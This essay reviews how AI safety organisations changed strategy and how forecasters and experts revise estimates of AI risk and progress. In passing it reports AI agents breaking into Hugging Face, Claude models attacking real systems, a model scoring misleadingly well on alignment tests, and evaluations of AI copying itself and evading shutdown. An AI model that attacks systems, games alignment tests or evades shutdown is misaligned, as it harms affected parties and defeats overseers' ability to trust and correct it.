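The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has twice changed strategy more drastically. In 2013 it gave up most of its public outreach to concentrate on mathematics. Its leaders believed that nobody understood reasoning and goals well enough to say, even in principle, how to build a safe superintelligence. They thought a small group could lay the foundations before companies needed them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016), part of this work, gives a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

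In 2017 MIRI started new lines of research and kept the results secret by default. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Malo Bourgon reported that this work had largely failed, meaning that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. In January 2024 Bourgon, by then chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research across the field was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI would therefore put policy first, public communication second and research third. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

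Bourgon's second reason was that the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public far more willing to discuss extinction, so persuasion seemed less hopeless than before.

MIRI didn't change its threat model, which is consistent, because the failure of a defence doesn't reduce the danger. It is less certain that MIRI's failure means the rest of the field will fail. Its research could have failed because alignment is too hard or because MIRI used the wrong approach, and the failure alone mostly supports the second explanation, since other groups were trying quite different methods. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately, based on claims about AI goals, that those methods will fail too, so the pessimism of 2024 depends more on these arguments than on MIRI's experience. Outsiders also can't check how badly the secret research went or what standard it was judged by.

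The new strategy depends on its own prediction, that governments will act in time if enough people understand the danger. Public understanding has grown more than most people would have guessed in 2020. Yoshua Bengio, whose work on deep learning helped make modern AI possible, briefed the UN Security Council on the year's AI incidents in the autumn of 2026. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his. MIRI can't claim much of the credit, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face probably did more than any book to bring the subject before the Council. Bengio still didn't expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it.

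Changing strategy can still be the right decision. If research has a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe and persuasion has a 3% chance, an organisation should choose persuasion even though it will probably fail.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a stated level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would either have matching safeguards in place or pause training until it did.

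Supporters expected the condition in such promises to act as a deadline inside the company, with training stopping if safeguards weren't ready in time. They also expected competitors to copy the policy, and thought governments could later turn the best version into law.

Much of this happened. Anthropic had its stricter safeguards ready when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI had published its own Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to write similar frameworks. California then passed a law, which Anthropic supported, requiring large developers to publish their frameworks.

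The promise to stop has held up less well. In its first framework, OpenAI ruled out releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, or developing one further if its risk remained "critical". In its April 2025 revision, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say so publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the danger.

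Anthropic went further in February 2026. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says the third version of its policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about the risk. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that month that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead.

Kaplan's argument has some force. If five companies had each made the promise and each had an independent 80% chance of keeping it, the chance that all five would keep it is 33%. But competitors were also racing in 2023, and Anthropic made the promise anyway. The argument would be more convincing if the original policy had said that the promise depended on other companies making it too. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic never had to stop training a model under the old policy, so it dropped the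 promise before the promise was tested.

Calvin had other complaints, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. One was that Anthropic had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules about models it uses only internally. Amodei responded by listing steps Anthropic had taken, including heavily filtering requests about biology, delaying the release of its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that these were large sacrifices, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

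The dispute is about what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure spreads them. In remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism, but he points out that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and he worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want to be hired.

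A recent case shows how well copying between companies works and how it falls short. After Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November it signed agreements with four respected organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine, among other things, whether training has encouraged models to work against their developers. But assessors' access depends on what OpenAI thinks each evaluation needs, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but says it clearly isn't what Altman promised. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different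 commitment, made under an accord with the White House.

Anthropic has replaced some of its old conditions with published goals that have dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves a goal from February that the company had "moderate confidence" of meeting by 1 January 2027. Anthropic would build an internal method for finding ways past its own filters against chemical and biological weapons, and the method had to find at least as much as all the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic declared the goal met on 6 October, after comparing the method's results with what outsiders had found on its biological filters from April to September. This is a good format for a prediction because it includes a deadline, a stated confidence, a comparison the method could have failed and a public archive. However, Anthropic grades itself, and goals of this kind don't require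 a company to promise what it will do if it misses one.

Late in 2026 Anthropic slowed down anyway. It postponed the main training of its next model from November by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 further employees to safety and security work, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a significant delay. Anthropic's decision is evidence against the cynical view that a company will slow down only if its own rules force it to.

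But Amodei no longer relies on other companies copying voluntary restraint. He now wants a law that would let regulators block a model's release and its training or use inside the company, along with limits on AI that improves AI. The voluntary frameworks were always supposed to lead to regulation, so this can count as the next stage of the old plan, but he is also admitting that voluntary frameworks can't do the job alone. The timing is awkward because Anthropic warned investors in November about a dramatic acceleration due to AI. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz called that a highly scary sentence to find in a share prospectus.

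### Whether to stay inside

Many people who fear advanced AI work for the companies building it. They reason, roughly, that someone will build it regardless, that careful people at the leading companies can make it safer, and that outsiders see too little of the work and see it too late. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, a job that hardly exists anywhere else.

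Sonnet 4.5 supports this reasoning. People with early access to the model's internals discovered before its release that its perfect score on alignment tests was misleading, and outsiders could not have discovered this in time. The same is true of much of Lindsey's work on why Claude models attacked real systems.

The theory also depends on the company acting on what insiders find, and several insiders stopped believing that it would act enough. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic that week prompted Benton's essay, described colleagues who had accepted that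 the race was happening and that they could only keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible.

In October Bengio asked safety-minded staff at AI companies to leave. He wrote that their safety work wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He granted that they had real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. He also described how he had told himself for years that any catastrophe was remote and that someone else would find the fix.

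Bengio had a conflict of interest, because he was also recruiting. He runs LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that groups like his lacked time and "people like you". The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. People who stay at AI companies have a larger conflict of interest. Anthropic's sale of shares had made many of its employees millionaires by November, when Bengio repeated in CBS News' *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that researchers should reconsider what they are doing.

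Whether leaving helps depends on how many people leave and where they go. Suppose a safety researcher's replacement would be 80% as useful. If she leaves alone, the company loses a fifth of her contribution, so she does more good by leaving if her work elsewhere is worth more than that fifth. If a hundred researchers leave together, their replacements may be only 30% as useful, and the company would lose 70% of their contribution. A mass departure would also be a much stronger warning and might slow the company down. Bengio seems to hope for a mass departure, but each reader of his letter has to decide without knowing what the others will do.

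Benton took the least wasteful option by moving to METR, which can publish conclusions that a company's staff can't. But METR's report on Anthropic depended on the company's own data and staff, so this kind of outside scrutiny works only while somebody inside is willing to provide access and answer questions. The strongest case for staying may be that people like Benton need colleagues inside the company.

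### Which changes followed a test

| Strategy | What its supporters predicted | What they had when they changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Detectors built on them would cope better with unfamiliar material | Experiments in which simpler probes did better |
| Full understanding of networks | Reliable detection of most problems by 2027 | Slow progress, useful partial tools and urgent new work |
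| MIRI's research | Foundations would be ready in time | Its leaders' judgement, partly about secret work |
| Promises to stop | A company would pause if safeguards weren't ready | A judgement that competitors wouldn't pause |
| Influence from inside | Careful staff would make the companies safer | Incidents, and resignations by some of those staff |

Only the first change clearly followed a test set in advance, and even then Google DeepMind hadn't announced beforehand what result would make it stop. The companies' promises to stop contained the most explicit conditions, but the companies rewrote those conditions instead of waiting to see whether they would be met.

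An explanation given after a change in strategy can still be right. MIRI's leaders knew their research better than anyone, and Anthropic's interpretability team could hardly have predicted the incidents that changed its priorities. Outsiders can ask who benefits from the change. Nanda's team dropped a method it had spent much of a year on, and published the embarrassing details. Anthropic's revision of its policy removed an obligation that might have cost it billions, so its reasons need more independent support. The later delay in training is therefore stronger evidence than anything the company wrote in February.

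The replacement strategies can also be tested. Lindsey's window of 6 to 18 months runs from June 2027 to June 2028, and by then it should be clear whether monitors that read a model's internal activity catch misbehaviour that other methods miss. Apollo's two reports on OpenAI will show how much an embedded evaluator is allowed to say. People who have decided to stay at an AI company could write down now what would make them leave, and give the note to a friend who doesn't work there.

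## How far forecasters and experts change their estimates

Researchers can check whether people change their minds when the evidence changes by asking them the same questions several times and recording each answer. The best data come from world politics, where many questions resolve within months. People who forecast AI developments have taken part in a large tournament, an eight-week debate and several repeated surveys. Their results are harder to interpret, because most questions about catastrophe won't resolve for decades and the surveys have not always asked the same people.

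### Frequent, small revisions

From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events and could revise them at any time. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 forecasters who had worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions each. On average, they made one revision per question, and a revision moved the probability by 20 percentage points.

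The researchers measured each person's habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a particular question couldn't affect both. They then split the group at the median for how often people revised and for how far. Their Brier scores ran from 0 to 2, so the scores here are halved to give the more familiar scale from 0 to 1:

| Habit | Forecasters | Average Brier score |
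|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent revisions | 164 | 0.146 |
| Large, frequent revisions | 93 | 0.187 |
| Small, infrequent revisions | 94 | 0.197 |
| Large, infrequent revisions | 164 | 0.216 |

Forecasters who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Those who revised often started no better than anyone else but finished much better, and they also read more of the news linked on the site. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly worse accuracy, even though it meant the forecaster had returned to the question.

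When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, the final forecasts got up to 4% worse, so these findings don't mean that forecasters should make smaller revisions. Small revisions are mostly a sign of a good first estimate, and a forecaster who starts from a bad one needs to make large revisions.

A forecaster *underreacts* if she moves in the right direction but not far enough, and *overreacts* if she goes too far. If news justifies a move from 40% to 60%, stopping at 50% is underreaction and going to 75% is overreaction. Outside a laboratory, nobody knows how large a move the news justifies, so Atanasov and colleagues used two indirect tests, which seemed to give conflicting results. In the first, larger revisions would have improved the final forecasts of 65% of people, and smaller ones would have improved those of only 25%, which suggests underreaction.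 In the second, most people's probabilities moved around more than a consistent forecaster's should, which suggests overreaction, and only those who made small revisions passed.

The results are compatible because one test measures where a forecaster ends up and the other measures how she got there. Suppose she goes from 50% to 80%, back to 55% and then to 75%, when the evidence justified 80%. Her overall change is too small, even though she overreacted to each piece of news. The overreaction shows in the squares of her changes, which add up to 0.19, whereas a consistent forecaster's should average about 0.06 for a move from 50% to 75% (the fall in p × (1 − p), from 0.25 to 0.19).

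The tournament's organisers also gave a random half of the forecasters an hour of training each season. It covered base rates, combining sources and revising in response to news, but the researchers write in Scientific American that they never explicitly told people to make small revisions. Trained forecasters were 8% to 10% more accurate, and their revisions were 12% smaller. The researchers attribute 29% of the improvement in accuracy to the smaller revisions, perhaps because people who start from a base rate react less to the latest news.

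These findings may not carry over to AI. Half of the political questions were open for less than three months, and the researchers warn that small revisions may work less well where big shifts are common. A single investigation can change an AI forecast a lot, as METR's report on Anthropic did in November 2026. A big revision still suggests that the earlier forecast was poor, but it would be a mistake to refuse to make one because good forecasters make small revisions.

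### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to make forecasts. Participants discussed their reasoning in teams and could win money for arguments that persuaded others. For questions about the distant future, the organisers rewarded people for correctly guessing what other participants would say.

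Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these final medians for the period to 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

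Different timelines explain only part of this gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and still six times as high with it.

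Several participants blamed the format. One said in the discussion of the announcement that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. A commenter noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters had dropped out. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions (59). In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he said that many colleagues saw recent progress as the same hype that had disappointed people before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

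The organisers went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still didn't want to change their forecasts. By then a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 had been $35 million.

The tournament had more effect on Scott Alexander, who only read about it, than on its participants. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%. He thought many of the superforecasters' arguments were bad, but lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25% because so many good forecasters disagreed with him.

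The way organisers asked the question changed estimates more than anything participants said to each other. In a survey of the public, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said the size of this effect had surprised the staff, and guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, but nobody had tested this. Until someone does, a small change in a stated risk of 0.4% or 3% deserves little weight.

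### Scoring the tournament in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that occurred. The first three are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
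| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). But all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the real ratio should be much closer to that of a single result, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

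Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have expected more change in every field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

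Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that just extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat the formula either.

Participants' accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI was, so the results don't support either the more worried or the less worried participants. Because the most and least worried had made largely similar forecasts, the outcomes could hardly show which group was right.

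But some superforecasters should have revised their estimates of the risk anyway. Someone who gave a low estimate mainly because she expected slow progress has reason to raise it when progress is faster, though someone who expected advanced AI to be harmless whenever it arrived has less reason to. The superforecasters themselves had said that general intelligence by 2070 would raise their estimate from 0.225% to 1%.

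### Eleven worried forecasters and eleven sceptics

The Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more conversation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how eleven people worried about AI spent eight weeks with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Participants held video calls in pairs and had to summarise each other's views, which they did well.

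The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the eleven people in the worried group lowered their estimates, and the sceptics were not the main reason. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI seriously after GPT-4.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into questions. For each question, people estimated how likely the event was and what their risk estimate would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out the estimate if it didn't. These are some of the group medians:

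| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | Worried | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | Worried | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | Worried | 5% | 2% | 24% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
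| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| AIs kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | Sceptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

For each group, the most informative event was a change of mind among its peers. If the safety researchers halved their estimates, the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs at all. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people assumed whatever had convinced their peers would convince them too, rather than planning to copy them. On this account, people didn't trust the other side's reasoning enough to assume the same about it.

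The question about the evaluators' finding was the best one for bringing the two sides together, but its answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Low starting estimates make such small changes partly unavoidable. By Carlsmith's rule, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%.

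All of these questions run until 2030, so the events still have time to happen. The clearest early result is on whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems, a question neither group considered very informative. The worried group had given this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Participants had said that the worried group's estimate would be 20% if AI succeeded and 24% if it didn't, and that success would put the sceptics' estimate at 0.12% rather than 0.10%. Anyone in either group who now finds the proof very alarming or reassuring is departing from what they said in 2023, and should explain why. The result on the evaluators' question is less clear. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that some safeguards had failed, but the break-in isn't a finding by evaluators that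 AI can do all three things on the list.

The participants may have good reasons to depart from their earlier answers, which they often gave after ten minutes' thought. In a quick forecast, the worried group said that the two deadly events would raise their estimate to 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, they said 17%, which was below their starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. They had also predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered them because of policy.

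More puzzlingly, the sceptics said that most milestones in AI ability would barely change their estimates. Much of their disagreement with the worried group seems to be about speed, so evidence of rapid progress should matter a great deal to them. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing a very bad outcome, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, and the worried group gave it 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics' median was 2450.

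The sceptics' resistance to the argument for worrying about AI is some evidence against it, but not nearly as much as a commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests. He wrote that if a long argument fails to persuade a group of people chosen for their forecasting record, that is a very strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. But superforecasters earned their reputation on political questions that resolved within a year or two, not on AI, and those in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of under 10% to the AI results that occurred.

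### Surveys that asked different people

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly with almost identical questions. One asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continues without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022, and by 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so researchers seem to have reacted strongly to a surprise.

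But the sample had changed too. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received about 700 replies from authors who had published at two large conferences, while its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received 2,778 from authors at six venues. Such a change can raise the average without anyone changing their mind. If 700 people give an event a 30% chance on average in both surveys, and 2,100 new people in the second survey give it 40%, the average rises to 37.5%.

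The new venues seem unlikely to explain the whole 13 years. If half of the 2023 respondents came from those venues, they would have had to expect such machines roughly 26 years sooner than the other respondents did to account for the change. Researchers probably did change their views, but these surveys can't show how many did or by how much.

The wording of the question again affected forecasts more than the news did. Other respondents in the same surveys forecast when machines could fully take over every occupation. Their answer was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The 2023 date was about 70 years later than the one for every task, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. People can find a survey to support almost any claim about what researchers expect, so it only makes sense to compare answers to the same question.

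### LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares their answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9.

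Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. These larger changes partly cancelled out in the averages.

Those nine months included some large surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in an earlier round, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Someone can be badly wrong about a programming test and still have good reasons to expect the economy to absorb AI slowly, so this error doesn't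 prove that the panel underreacted.

The panel's forecast for METR's time horizons is easier to criticise. When the 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

The panel's forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies about 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months, which matches the trend METR had measured from 2019 to 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland were already using doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months, and a four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours. The panel seems to have known the latest measurement but kept the old growth rate.

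Readers can also mistake a correction to how a forecast is described for a change in the forecast. In one LEAP question, people predicted which scenario of AI progress the panel would later judge closest to what had happened. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute first reported their answers as ordinary probabilities of each scenario. After readers objected, it revised the wording, but the forecasts stayed the same.

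### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel, compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that superforecasters and the public had been the furthest behind. AI researchers had done better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too fast:

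| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
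| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 (the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids) |

The mathematics forecast was the least accurate. The median answer from more than 1,000 researchers was 28 years too late. Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027.

His rule is to read company leaders' "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code fits this rule, at least for code at Anthropic, where it came true within 18 months.

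Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the old one because he couldn't tell whether the new one would last. He also assumed that test scores rise in equal steps. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year would bring it to 12% after four more years. But if the odds of a correct answer double every year, which is closer to how such scores usually rise, it would reach 40%. He writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

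His comparison is informal, and he chose the items and marked his own work. Several of the items have the same cause, so they aren't all separate failures. Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do and how much people would pay for it, but they rightly expected little effect on total output and employment by then.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts for 2025 were too high on one software test and too low on revenue, so people who expect such AI soon can still overestimate some developments and underestimate others.

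### What helps people revise

Only the hour of training has been tested in a randomised trial, which used short political questions. The evidence for other methods is weaker, though some of it is persuasive.

Written forecasts help because people misremember what they predicted, as many of Tetlock's experts did. Todd could see that two of his LEAP forecasts were too slow and had fallen outside his stated range. For an earlier article without formal forecasts, he could only judge that about three of his expectations were on track and three or four were too slow. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt wrote that his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 had gone from about 15% to just under 30%, which lets readers score both estimates later. He added that his guesses were rather unstable. Forecasters should also write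 down what a simple extension of the trend would predict, since the tournament's participants couldn't beat one.

Conditional questions require people to say in advance how much a surprise should change their estimates. The answers are rough, as the worried group's change from 37% to 17% shows, so it is worth asking again after people have had more time to think. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked LEAP's members how likely various disasters would be under particular scenarios of AI progress. If the Institute asks the same people again once they know which scenario came true, it can compare the change they predicted with the change they made, which very few studies have done.

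The best indicator the two sides have agreed on so far would close only about 5% of the gap between them. Several together might do more, but the organisers didn't ask what people would believe if two or three of the events happened. The indicators are still useful for showing what each side's view depends on. For example, a worried researcher can now see that a demonstration of dangerous abilities might persuade the sceptics but a theoretical breakthrough would not.

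Regular reviews should help people who would otherwise forget about a question, since forecasters who revised frequently were more accurate. But re-entering the same number didn't help, so a review needs to include a search for new evidence. Forecasters who review only on a fixed schedule can also miss important news. METR's result came out 18 days after the LEAP survey opened, too late for anyone who had already answered. A forecaster could also plan to reconsider early if a measure nears her year-end forecast well before the end of the year, as METR's did in May.
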